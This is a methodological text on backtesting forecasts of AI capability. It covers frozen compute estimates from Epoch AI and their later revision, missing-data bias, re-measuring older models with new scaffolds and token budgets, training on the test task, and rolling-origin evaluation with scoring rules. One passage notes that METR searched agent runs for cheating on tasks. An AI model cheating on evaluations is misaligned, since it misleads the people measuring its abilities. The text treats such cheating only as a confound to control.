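Derived columns are riskier. The November documentation defines a frontier model as one in the top five by training compute when it was released, while a July 2026 copy of Epoch AI's *AI models* uses the top ten. Both rankings depend on estimates that can change later. In the list of models above 1e25 operations, Claude Opus 4 has the second-highest estimate, 1.5e26. If that estimate were lowered to 5e25, the model would drop to a three-way tie for fourth. Because revising one model's estimate can change which others count as frontier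 models, the tester should recalculate the ranking from the estimates available at the forecast date.

Some publication dates are approximate. Epoch AI enters the 15th if it knows only the month, and 1 July if it knows only the year. The date also records when the model was published, not when its compute was estimated. Epoch AI aims to add major models within two weeks of release, but a model can be listed for months before anyone fills in its compute. Only 1,429 of the 3,731 models in the November documentation have a compute figure.

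### Freezing an estimate

Epoch AI publishes the whole database as a single CSV file, so the best source is the last copy archived before the forecast date. The tester can look for it in the same places as old leaderboards and should save the documentation from the same time. If no copy survives, dated articles and forum posts can show what people believed, though they cover fewer models.

For each model, the tester records the estimate, the published interval, the method and the evidence available at the time. Anything disclosed later goes in a separate field with its own date, so nobody overwrites the old figure. The table shows a record for Claude Opus 4.

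| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimate | 1.5e26 operations |
| Label | Speculative |
| Published range | "Probably" 5e25 to 2e26 |
| Method | Comparison with other models |
| Evidence at the time | Larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1e25 to 4e25); perhaps similar in scale to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 |
| Source copy | Epoch AI's list, saved 24 November 2026 |
| Later disclosure | 4 December 2026: Anthropic says public estimates for its models have typically been too high, but gives no figure for this one |

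A saved copy may contain text written long before the copy was made. The list saved in November 2026 still describes Llama 4 Behemoth as being in training and refers to the state of image models "as of mid-2025". Its estimate for Claude Opus 4 was therefore probably public long before November 2026, but the saved copy proves only that it was public by then. An earlier copy would show whether the estimate was public sooner.

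### Three histories

*Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch AI's database saved in March 2025, gives the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B as 3.8e25 operations, with the label "Confident". The list saved in November 2026 gives the same number. For models like this one, with published parameter and token counts, today's value is probably a fair substitute for a missing old one.

The November list gives no compute figure for OpenAI's o3, only a note that OpenAI probably used more than 1e25 operations. But a footnote in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (September 2025) includes o3 among models that used less than three times GPT-4's compute. With GPT-4 at 2.1e25, o3 would be below about 6.3e25. A tester who read only the database would treat o3's compute as missing, although a careful forecaster that autumn could have put it between 1e25 and 6.3e25.

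The clearest revision concerns Anthropic's later Opus 4 models. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about compute on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that their pretraining took about 3e26 operations, but he lowered the estimate in December 2026 in a discussion started by backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*. His earlier figures of 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter give 3.0e26 operations under the formula. He now suggests about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3e25.

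His estimate of the hardware fell by only half, from the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000. He had assumed that Anthropic trained the models with 8-bit numbers and now thinks it used 16-bit numbers, which these chips process half as fast. Epoch AI counts operations the same way for every number format, so a tester who converts between chips and operations needs to record which format the estimate assumed.

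### Anthropic's correction

Nesov was responding to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief science officer states that public estimates of the compute used to train Anthropic's models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 1e26 operations. According to backslashN, Anthropic later clarified that this figure includes training after pretraining.

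According to Kaplan, as reported in the Chinese news article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), training methods have improved so fast that they account for most of the growth in capability. Total compute is now a much poorer guide to capability, in his account, than pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. This would explain why the errors tend to run in one direction, because anyone who infers a very capable model's compute from older models will guess too high if methods have improved more than expected.

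The statement is hard to enter in a database because it gives a limit for "most" of a group without naming the models. Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 1e26. The limit also doesn't cover Claude Opus 4, which came out in 2025. The statement makes the estimate of 1.5e26 for that model look less likely, but it would be wrong to replace the estimate with a number below 1e26 and call it disclosed. Anthropic also has a stake in the matter, because it has argued since June 2026 that regulators should lower their compute threshold for large developers to 1e25.

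### Models with no figure at all

Costa checked a sample of 62 models for missing data, using compute figures frozen on 12 August 2026. Of the 27 closed models, 19 have no compute estimate, including every closed model in the sample released in 2026. All 35 models with downloadable weights have a compute estimate, but none has a METR time horizon. Twenty-six of the closed models have a time horizon, but only seven of those also have a compute estimate.

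The missing figures are disproportionately for the recent, highly capable models that a forecaster most wants to explain. A developer that releases a model's weights usually reveals its size and often the amount of training data, while developers of closed models have commercial reasons to keep both secret. Developers have also become more secretive over time, and inferring compute from benchmark scores works worst for new models and reasoning models.

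Dropping models whose training compute is undisclosed can bias a fit. Suppose two models trained with 1e24 operations score 10 and 20, two with 1e25 score 30 and 40, and two with 1e26 score 50 and 60. The average score rises by 20 points for each tenfold increase in compute. If developers keep compute secret for every model that scores above 35, only the models scoring 10, 20 and 30 remain. The fitted slope falls to 15 points, and the line predicts 45 for a model with 1e26 operations, when the true average is 55. The line is too flat because it is fitted to only the worse of the two models at 1e25.

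If secrecy depended only on compute, so that both models at 1e26 were missing and the other four remained, the slope would still be 20, but the fit would be less certain and would have to extrapolate further. If secrecy increases over time, the remaining models will have used older training methods, so the fit will tend to underestimate a new model's capability at a given amount of compute.

A tester can keep models with missing compute estimates in the fit by giving each a wide range of possible compute, based on evidence from the time such as the developer's spending or stock of chips. The range can't come from benchmark scores, because the fit would then partly be using scores to predict themselves. If including these models changes the result a lot, the seven or so models with complete data were not enough to support it. Forecasting from release date avoids the need for compute estimates,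 and in one backtest it also worked better than forecasting from compute.

### How a revision changes the growth rate

Suppose the largest training run used 1e25 operations in one year and an estimated 1.5e26 two years later. That is a 15-fold increase, or about 3.9-fold a year. If the later estimate is then revised to 5e25, the increase is fivefold, or about 2.2-fold a year.

The forecast changes even more than the growth rate. Extrapolating two more years gives 2.25e27 operations from the original figures and 2.5e26 from the revised ones. A threefold error in the last figure becomes a ninefold error in the forecast because the last figure affects both the starting point and the slope. For a line on a log scale through two points L years apart, an error of a factor k in the second point changes a forecast d years ahead by a factor of k^(1 + d/L).

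A single number doesn't show this problem, so the tester should draw compute values from the interval published at the time. Each run of the backtest draws a value for every model, refits the trend and makes a forecast. A thousand runs give a range of forecasts. If the later figure in the example had Claude Opus 4's published range of 5e25 to 2e26, growth would be between 2.2-fold and 4.5-fold a year. The logarithmic midpoint of that compute range is 1e26, below the recorded estimate of 1.5e26, so the tester has to decide in advance where to centre the draws.

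The choice of interval matters more. Taken literally, the "Speculative" label puts Claude Opus 4 between about 5e24 and 5e27 operations. In the example, growth could then be anything from a fall of 30% a year to a 22-fold rise, a range too wide to be useful for forecasting. The range in the notes is better as the main choice because it reflects evidence about that particular model, although Epoch AI does not say how confident it is in that range. The label's interval can be used to check how much the conclusion depends on this choice.

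Drawing a separate error for each model assumes the errors are independent, but Kaplan's statement suggests they are not. A simple remedy is to draw one error shared by all of a developer's models and a smaller one for each model. As with time horizons, an error common to all the estimates leaves the growth rate unchanged, but if only the recent estimates are too high, the estimated growth rate will be too high. For forecast dates before December 2026, the shared error should be as likely to be positive as negative, because shifting it downwards would give the forecaster information that Anthropic had not yet released.

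### When to use the old figure and when the corrected one

Testing the forecaster's reasoning requires the compute estimate that was public at the forecast date. Someone who used 1.5e26 FLOP in 2025 because it was the best public estimate may have reasoned well and still been wrong. Replacing that figure with a corrected value would test a forecast that nobody could have made. Keeping the estimate's original uncertainty interval also makes the judgement fairer, since a forecaster who treated a speculative number as exact ignored a warning that was already public.

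A study of how compute relates to capability needs the corrected figure. Suppose the two models in the growth example differ by 30 points on some capability scale. Capability then rises by about 26 points per tenfold increase in compute with the original figures, and by about 43 with the corrected ones. The original figure would make compute look less effective than it was. Even the corrected slope does not isolate the effect of compute, because training methods also improved between the two models.

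Backtesting a forecast about compute itself requires both the estimates available at the forecast date and the best estimates available now. In September 2025, for example, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The tester should keep the inputs to that prediction as they were in September 2025, but score it using the best evidence now available about both models. If that evidence is only another pair of wide, overlapping intervals, the tester should score the prediction as unresolved.

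## Measuring older models again with better methods

A model's score on the same benchmark can change after its release because a later team may run it with better prompts, better tools or more compute. The new score is evidence of what the model could already do when it came out, but it does not show what anyone knew at the time.

A backtest can use re-measured scores to define the outcome of a forecast, or the date when a capability was first present, but it must not include them in the forecaster's data before the new scores were published. From that date on, the forecaster can use them, even for models that are years old.

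### Two tracks for one model

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) gives two scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark in the example specification. A model needs a scaffold for these tasks, a program that gives it tools and passes the results back to it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks with the paper's own simple scaffold, limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens per attempt, and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use the same model.

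| | Forecaster's track | Capability track |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What had anyone shown by the forecast date? | What could the model do at release? |
| About 33%, simple scaffold | Usable once the paper was out, in early 2025 | A lower bound, which 62.2% replaces |
| 62.2%, best public scaffold | Usable from the day the leaderboard showed it, no later than March 2025 | Applies from the model's release in 2024 |
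| Date when this model passed 60% | The day the leaderboard showed it | No later than the release date |

The 62.2% score was already on the leaderboard when Pimpale and colleagues published their 33%, so a tester has to sort scores by publication date and can't assume that low scores came first.

The capability track gives only a latest possible date, because finding a better scaffold for an earlier model would make the date earlier. The track also needs a rule for what counts as the old model. The best scaffolds for this benchmark use separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again. Someone could have written those prompts on the day the model was released, so the score is fair evidence of what the model could do. If a scaffold passed the hard steps to a newer model, the result would no longer count as the old model's.

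The example specification raises an alarm when the best score on the leaderboard rises by ten points in six months. A better scaffold for an old model could trigger the alarm even if no new model had been released. The as-of rule allows that alarm because forecasters at the time saw the same rise, but the analyst should decide in advance whether better tools count as progress. If they don't count, a leaderboard with a fixed setup is a better source. SWE-bench has one that uses the same simple scaffold for every model, and its maintainers deliberately do not tune the scaffold for higher scores.

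New scores for older models can also replace the old ones on a public page. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports a major upgrade to its scaffold, test environments and token limits on 12 February 2026. Epoch AI then retested key models, and their performance improved significantly. The default graph now shows only results from the new version. A backtest with forecast dates in 2025 that used this graph would give the forecaster scores that nobody had until February 2026.

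Forecasts also have to specify the setup. Pimpale and colleagues, whose backtest is described in the next section, predicted that models would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified by January 2026 with simple scaffolds and 87% with the best ones. Checking the first prediction requires running the models of that date with their simple scaffold. Comparing it with the top leaderboard score would make a correct forecast look far too low.

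### How much the scaffold matters

Any single scaffold is likely to miss tasks that the model could solve with another. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five coding agents, all using GPT-4o, on 300 software issues. The best agent solved 147 (49%), while at least one of the five solved 184 (61%). Only 52 issues were solved by all five. The combined figure overstates what a user could get, because the user would need a way to tell which agent had the right answer.

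A model can also get the same score with two scaffolds while solving different tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% (32 of 39 tasks) with each of two scaffolds on CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce published computational results. The outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks, so the model must have solved six tasks with only the first scaffold and six with only the second, and 38 with at least one of them. Some of these differences may be luck, because a model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next.

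More elaborate scaffolds do not always help. METR mostly uses two general-purpose ones. ReAct lets the model take an action, see the result and repeat. Triframe has copies of the model suggest a strategy, propose several actions and rate them, then carries out only the action with the highest rating. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have optimized for their own models. In repeated resampling of the results, Claude Code did better than ReAct 50.7% of the time with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex did better than Triframe 14.5% of the time with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

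The published record can also lag because researchers test models under poor conditions. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an audit by Gringras and Salahshoor of 4,766 papers that evaluate language models. The median paper's results were 10.85 points behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at the time of the evaluation. By Epoch AI's figure for recent progress, 14 points a year, that gap is about nine months. A forecaster who relied on papers would therefore have had an outdated view of model capabilities, even if the published results were never revised.

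### Computing budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much a bigger budget improves results when the scaffold stays the same. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on their five main benchmarks. Each model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the scaffold summarized earlier steps when the record became too long for the model. The table shows the average gain from increasing a typical published budget to theirs.

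| Benchmark | Typical budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

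The first two gains varied so much that the reported spread is almost as large as the average, and the FrontierMath result covers only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the starting budgets were already large. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. An elicitation gap is therefore meaningful only if the starting and increased budgets are both stated.

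Bigger budgets help some models more than others. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the later ones. McFadyen and colleagues also measured how much scores rose with each tenfold increase in budget once a model had begun to solve tasks. Newer models generally gained more on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and a set of cybersecurity tasks. Testing every model at one small budget can therefore make progress look slower than it was.

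Time horizons are especially sensitive to the token budget, because long tasks use the most tokens. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One of its tests simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models released from August 2024 to February 2026 performed better with larger budgets, with no plateau in the tested range.

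The token budget can also change which model ranks first, as *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found on all three of its benchmarks. On a set of mathematics problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B led with 71.0%. When only problems that the models had finished were counted, Qwen-3 32B led with 86.7%. GPT-OSS had led the first ranking because it finished more often within the limit. Both rankings are useful, but they measure different things, so a backtest that switches between them halfway would show a false change of leader.

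The rules for submitting answers also affect the results. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Telling the model whether each answer was right raised the gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.3 to 15.5 points. This feedback is reasonable to assume for code that users can test, but for an expert question there is rarely someone available who already knows the answer.

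### How to run the old model again

The tester starts by recording the exact version of the model. "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", for example, can refer to either of two models, because Anthropic released an upgraded version under the same name in October 2024. A service may also redirect an old name to a newer model.

The next step is to repeat the original test with its original setup. If this does not reproduce the old score, something other than elicitation has changed, and comparing the old score with one from a new setup would be misleading. The Center for AI Safety did this kind of check for a current model in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Its staff fixed faults in the testing software and then reproduced the scores that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. The original setup is often unknown, though. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources of scores for the benchmarks they studied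 and found that 42 gave no token budget. When the budget is missing, a tester can try several plausible budgets and report the range of scores.

Older and newer models then all get the same modern setup. METR came close to this in its early measurements, where, according to Epoch AI, most models used one METR scaffold, with slight changes for o1 and o1-preview. A shared scaffold can still favour one model, though. In METR's preliminary tests, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. A fair compromise is to try the same short list of scaffolds on every model and pick each model's scaffold by the same rule.

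Testers should choose an old model's prompt on one set of tasks and measure its score on another. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and each one's measured score has an independent error of 2 points. The one that scores highest will look about 3 points better than it really is. Using separate tasks for the final score removes this bias. METR keeps the small development set on which it chooses a scaffold separate from its main test set. The development set can also show whether an old model needs a different message format or simpler tools.

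For budgets, McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched amounts over a wide range. One long run can supply much of that range. If a run first reaches its final score s after κ tokens, its score at a budget of t tokens is

S(t) = s if κ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

Averaging this over all runs gives a curve of score against budget without a separate experiment at each point. The curve is only approximate when the model knows its budget. METR tells its agents how many tokens remain, and an agent that expects to run out may hurry to submit an answer, which it would not do early in a long run. METR therefore retested Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code on a budget of 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, and the time horizon barely changed.

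Repeated runs reduce the effect of luck. If a model has an even chance of solving a task, its success rate estimated from six runs has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Over 100 such tasks, the standard error of the average falls to about 2 points. One lucky success could also determine the date assigned to a new capability. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two independent runs. A model with a 5% chance of success on each of five runs would solve a task at least once 23% of the time, but at least twice only 2% of the time.

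The record must include failed and unfinished runs. Suppose six of ten runs finish within a small budget and average 80. With a larger budget, the other four also finish and average 50. The overall average falls to 68, although no run got worse. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports a partial case. A small model's scores seemed to fall as the budget grew, but the drop disappeared when the comparison covered only configurations with at least three finished runs at every budget. Counting unfinished runs as failures avoids the problem when the goal is to measure what a model can do within a given budget.

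Evaluators also need to find out why each run failed. METR examined tasks on which Claude Code or Codex did much worse than METR's own scaffolds and found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. It rescored those runs and also searched all the runs for cheating. Searching only the newest models' runs for cheating would lower their scores relative to the older ones.

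### Withdrawn models and modern tools

Developers eventually withdraw most closed models, and outsiders can then no longer test them. Kwa and colleagues used substitutes for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but a substitute released later than the original may be more capable. If its time horizon is 1.5 times as long and horizons double every 207 days, using the original's release date places the capability about four months too early. The table should therefore give the substitute's own name and release date, and the tester should check whether the conclusion holds without it.

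A tester can apply a corrected scoring program to a model's saved answers, as METR did with its recent runs, but can't use them to find out what the model would have done with better tools. Testers can rerun models with downloadable weights as long as someone keeps a copy and suitable hardware. A re-measured series will therefore tend to include more open models and fewer of the closed ones that often led the field. The best precaution is to test a closed model thoroughly before its announced withdrawal and keep complete records of the runs.

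A modern scaffold can also put an old model at a disadvantage. METR developed Triframe for o1-preview and regards it as optimized mostly for reasoning models. An earlier model might confuse Triframe's adviser, actor and rater roles and do worse than in a simple loop. Memory limits cause similar trouble. McFadyen and colleagues' program summarizes earlier steps only after they exceed 130,000 tokens, which wouldn't help a model with an 8,000-token context window. If an old model scores lower with the modern setup than with its original one, the drop mostly reflects tools that don't fit the model, and the higher score is the better estimate of its capability.

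### Uneven effort and leaked answers

Testers usually work hardest on the models that interest them most. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Kwa and colleagues spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two models and less on the rest. If those two come late in the series, some of the apparent progress comes from the extra tuning. Setting the same number of tuning hours for each model, and reporting that number, would limit the bias. Equal hours could still favor recent models, because engineers know more about getting good work out of them.

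Leaked answers also tend to favour newer models. A model from 2026 may have trained on a test published in 2025, which a model from 2023 can't have seen. McFadyen and colleagues warn that this may have happened with the public FrontierMath problems. Developers can check their own training data for leaks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a comparison of 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with similar meaning. Outsiders can't do this for most closed models, whose training data are secret, so private or newly written tasks are safer. Old models can also benefit from leaks if the modern setup lets them search the web, where the answers may have since appeared.

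### Newer models trained for the format of the test

Developers can raise scores without leaking a single answer, by training models on material that resembles the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, examined the effect of this on 56 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They used MMLU, the multiple-choice test from the section on revised benchmarks, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. To compare models trained with equal compute, they fitted

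accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here C is training compute, and c is the point on the log scale at which scores begin to rise above r, the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. The lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, which suggests that the newer ones had already seen a lot of similar material.

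Two further experiments support this explanation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the extra training to only some copies of the older models. Those copies scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the other copies, similar to the lead of the newer models. They also changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. In the usual format, which uses the probability the model assigns to each answer, newer models led by about 1 point or less. When the same questions appeared as multiple choice, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Memorized answers would probably have helped in both formats, so skill at multiple choice is the likelier cause.

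A backtest that used raw MMLU scores to measure general progress would therefore count some test preparation as new ability. In this sample, the post-November 2023 improvement in the best scores for a given amount of compute was about a sixth as large after the adjustment. The adjusted scores belong on the capability track, labeled as requiring extra training. They show what someone could have got from an older model by training it further, which is a stronger intervention than a better prompt and usually requires access to the weights.

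Some models keep their lead even after all models have had the same preparation for a test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared base models with versions that had been trained further, which scored 27 points higher on average. That lead almost vanished after a short round of reinforcement learning adapted all the models to the task. But models trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent advantage, so their original scores seem to have reflected better reasoning as well as familiarity with the test.

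### When a jump becomes a gradual rise

A measured score can be written as the model's potential score minus a shortfall due to imperfect elicitation. The apparent jump from one model to the next is then

jump = (rise in potential) + (fall in shortfall).

Measuring the older models again with equal elicitation is meant to remove the second part. In this invented example, testers adopted a better scaffold just as model C came out.

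| Model | Release | Score at release | Re-measured with the better scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2025 | 20% | 36% |
| B | July 2025 | 24% | 48% |
| C | January 2026 | 60% | 60% |

The published scores jump by 36 points between B and C. On the re-measured scores, each model is 12 points better than the one before, so the other 24 points came from the scaffold. The capability track now rises steadily, but the forecaster's track still has the jump. A backtest that used the re-measured scores of A and B to predict C would credit the indicator with a warning that nobody could have given in 2025.

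The jump would have remained if A and B had stayed near 20% and 24% with the better scaffold, or if they had improved a little and then levelled off, however large their budgets. Measuring again can even make a jump bigger, if the first measurement understated the newer model's score by more than the older models' scores. This is a real possibility with small budgets, since AISI found faster progress at the frontier when it allowed more tokens.

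In recent cybersecurity tests by AISI, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceeded the earlier trend in time horizons. Unequal token budgets can't explain the break, because AISI measured the trend with the same limit of 2.5 million tokens for every model. Larger budgets would probably widen the gap, since newer models gained more from them on McFadyen and colleagues' cybersecurity tasks. The size of the break is uncertain because both models solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so AISI could not tell at what length they would begin to fail. AISI also does not know whether the two results are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

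Re-measurement also can't show a gradual rise where no intermediate models exist. Smaller models sometimes fill that gap. Without extra training, the older models in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study did no better than chance on MMLU until training compute reached about 1.3e22 operations. After training on 64,000 relevant examples, they began to improve at about 5.6e20 operations, 23 times less, and their scores then rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. Someone who had given small models this training in advance could have predicted the ability.

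## Running the forecast again at each past date

The tester can run the backtest once they have dated scores, refitted indices and separate tracks for re-measured models. Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the fit and the forecast at a series of successive dates. The tester needs more than one date because the choice of date can affect the results. The documentation for Forecast Pro, a commercial forecasting program, calls a test from one date a "snapshot" and warns that choosing a date just before or after a dramatic event may completely change the results. For AI, the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 was such an event.

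### The procedure

The forecast dates should follow a rule, such as the first day of every quarter once at least 15 models have scores. The rest is a loop built on the query for past leaderboards:

```
for each forecast date T:
    data = leaderboard_on(the day before T)
    apply the rules for including models and benchmarks to data
    refit any index, or link between benchmark versions, on data
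    for each candidate method:
        test it on dates before T, using only data
    method = the candidate with the smallest error in those tests
    fit method to all of data
    for each forecast distance d:
        save the method's forecast and interval for T + d
        save the no-change and trend forecasts for T + d
for each saved forecast whose outcome is known:
    score it
```

Each rerun should include the choice of method, using only the data available at that date. Picking the best curve using the whole record and then backtesting only that one would let later data influence the results, even if each fit used only earlier observations.

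The further ahead the forecasts, the fewer the tester can score. If the tester holds out six periods, the loop gives six forecasts one period ahead and five forecasts two periods ahead. In general, P held-out periods give P − d + 1 forecasts d periods ahead. To compare errors at 3 and 12 months ahead, the tester should use the same target dates for both. Otherwise, one average may include a turbulent year that the other leaves out.

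### How much history to fit

In *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, Clark and McCracken (2011) describe three ways of choosing the data for each fit. With an expanding window, which they call the recursive scheme, the tester refits the model at every forecast date on all the data available by then. With a moving window, the tester also refits at every forecast date, but only on a set number of the latest observations. Under the fixed scheme, the tester fits the model once, at the first forecast date. Forecast Pro does this when it moves the forecast date forward without re-estimating the model. The fixed scheme is quick, but it tests the model as if it would never be refit on new data.

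The choice of fitting window matters most after a change of trend. Suppose capability rose by 8 points a year for three years and then by 15 points a year for one year, with models spread evenly over time. A straight line fitted to all four years has a slope of 9.1 points a year. A line fitted to the last two years has a slope of 11.5, and a line fitted to the last year has a slope of 15. But if models arrive at a steady rate, the slope from one year of data has about eight times the standard error of the slope from four years.

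For AI, it is better to set the length of a moving window in months than in number of models. Releases have become more frequent, so the latest 20 models may cover a year or more at an early forecast date but only a few months at a recent one.

The tester also has to decide how much of the record to use before the first forecast. Starting later gives better estimates but leaves fewer forecasts to score. Clark and McCracken report that the literature contains little on how best to divide the record. Because AI's record is short, both parts will be shorter than the tester would like.

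### Baselines and scores

Every backtest needs simple forecasts for comparison. The no-change forecast is the latest known value. The trend forecast adds to that value d times the slope of a straight line through the recent record. If a complicated method can't beat both, its complexity hasn't improved the forecast. The no-change forecast is hard to beat over a few weeks, but the trend forecast is harder to beat over a year in a series that climbs steadily.

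For forecasts ŷ and outcomes y, the root mean squared error is

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²].

It has the same units as the forecast, and large misses weigh heavily because the formula squares them. For interval forecasts running from lᵢ to uᵢ, the coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside:

coverage = (1/n) × (number of cases with lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ).

Good 90% intervals should have coverage near 90%, but small samples make this hard to check. With 36 independent forecasts, perfectly calibrated 90% intervals will usually show coverage anywhere from 80% to 100%. Coverage also ignores width, so a forecaster can raise it by widening the intervals.

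A proper scoring rule removes that temptation. Under such a rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. One example is the pinball loss, which scores a forecast q of the τ-quantile, the value that the outcome should stay below with probability τ:

loss = τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q.

A small increase in q lowers the loss at rate τ when the outcome is above q and raises it at rate 1 − τ when the outcome is below. These effects balance on average when the outcome has probability τ of being below q, so the true τ-quantile gives the lowest expected loss.

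To score a 90% interval, the tester adds the losses for its two ends, using τ = 0.05 for the lower end and τ = 0.95 for the upper. If the outcome is 70, an interval of 40 to 60 has a loss of 11, while 40 to 75 has a loss of 1.75. If the outcome is 50, the narrower interval has a loss of 1, and the wider one still has a loss of 1.75.

### Six methods on 38 models

Pimpale and colleagues ran a backtest of this kind before making their forecasts for 2026. They took 38 models with downloadable weights from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, along with their scores on its six benchmarks: IFEval, BBH, MATH Level 5, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size and tested each method on three splits with an expanding window. They fitted the method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and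 tested it on the third, then fitted it to the first three and tested it on the fourth.

Each of the six methods combines one of two inputs, a model's release date or the logarithm of its training compute, with one of three routes. Pimpale and colleagues adjusted compute for models trained on more data than is efficient for their size. They estimated each model's loss from its size and data, then found the smallest amount of compute that would give the same loss.

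The direct route fits an S-curve, σ(ax + b), from the input x to the benchmark score, using only frontier models. A model is on the frontier if no model with a lower value of x has a higher score. The other two routes first predict an intermediate measure of general capability with a straight line fitted to the frontier models, then convert that measure into a benchmark score with an S-curve fitted to all the models.

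The intermediate measure is either the Chatbot Arena Elo rating or the first principal component of the benchmark scores, which is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. Pimpale and colleagues calculated this component without the target benchmark and recalculated its weights for each split.

The table gives the average RMSE for frontier models in the test groups, where 0.01 is one percentage point.

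| Route | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through the principal component | 0.082 | 0.105 |

Forecasting from release date through the principal component gave the smallest error. Pimpale and colleagues used the method with the second-smallest error, release date through Elo, for their later forecasts because most closed frontier models have an Elo rating, but some lack the benchmark scores needed to calculate the principal component.

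They also tested the second step alone, giving it each model's actual capability measure and scoring all models, not just those on the frontier. The error was 0.068 with the principal component, 0.080 with Elo, 0.102 with compute and 0.146 with release date. Release date does badly here because small and large models come out at the same time. It does much better at predicting only frontier models.

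One old model, Dolly v2 12B, may explain part of the poor result for compute through Elo. Its Elo rating of 822 is 183 points below that of any other model in the oldest group. It also used the least compute in that group, so no model with less compute can beat it and it is automatically on the compute frontier. A point that low at the left end makes the first fitted line too steep. The model usually isn't on the date frontier, because an earlier model, Vicuna 7B, did better.

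### How much the 0.082 shows

The errors come from very few models. On MMLU-Pro, the paper's appendix shows only four models on the date frontier after the first group: Qwen1.5 32B, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B and Qwen2.5 72B. The same models recur across benchmarks. Llama 3 70B, for example, is on the date frontier for four of the six. The frontier also depends on the input, so the date and compute methods were probably scored on partly different models. A difference of 0.013 between the two best methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

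Pimpale and colleagues report no result for a no-change forecast, but their appendix allows a rough calculation. If the forecast for every frontier model in a test group is the best score in the earlier groups, the average error over groups and benchmarks is about 0.06. Pooling all the errors before taking the square root gives 0.08 to 0.10, depending on exactly where the groups begin. On either calculation, the no-change forecast does about as well as the best of the six methods, or better.

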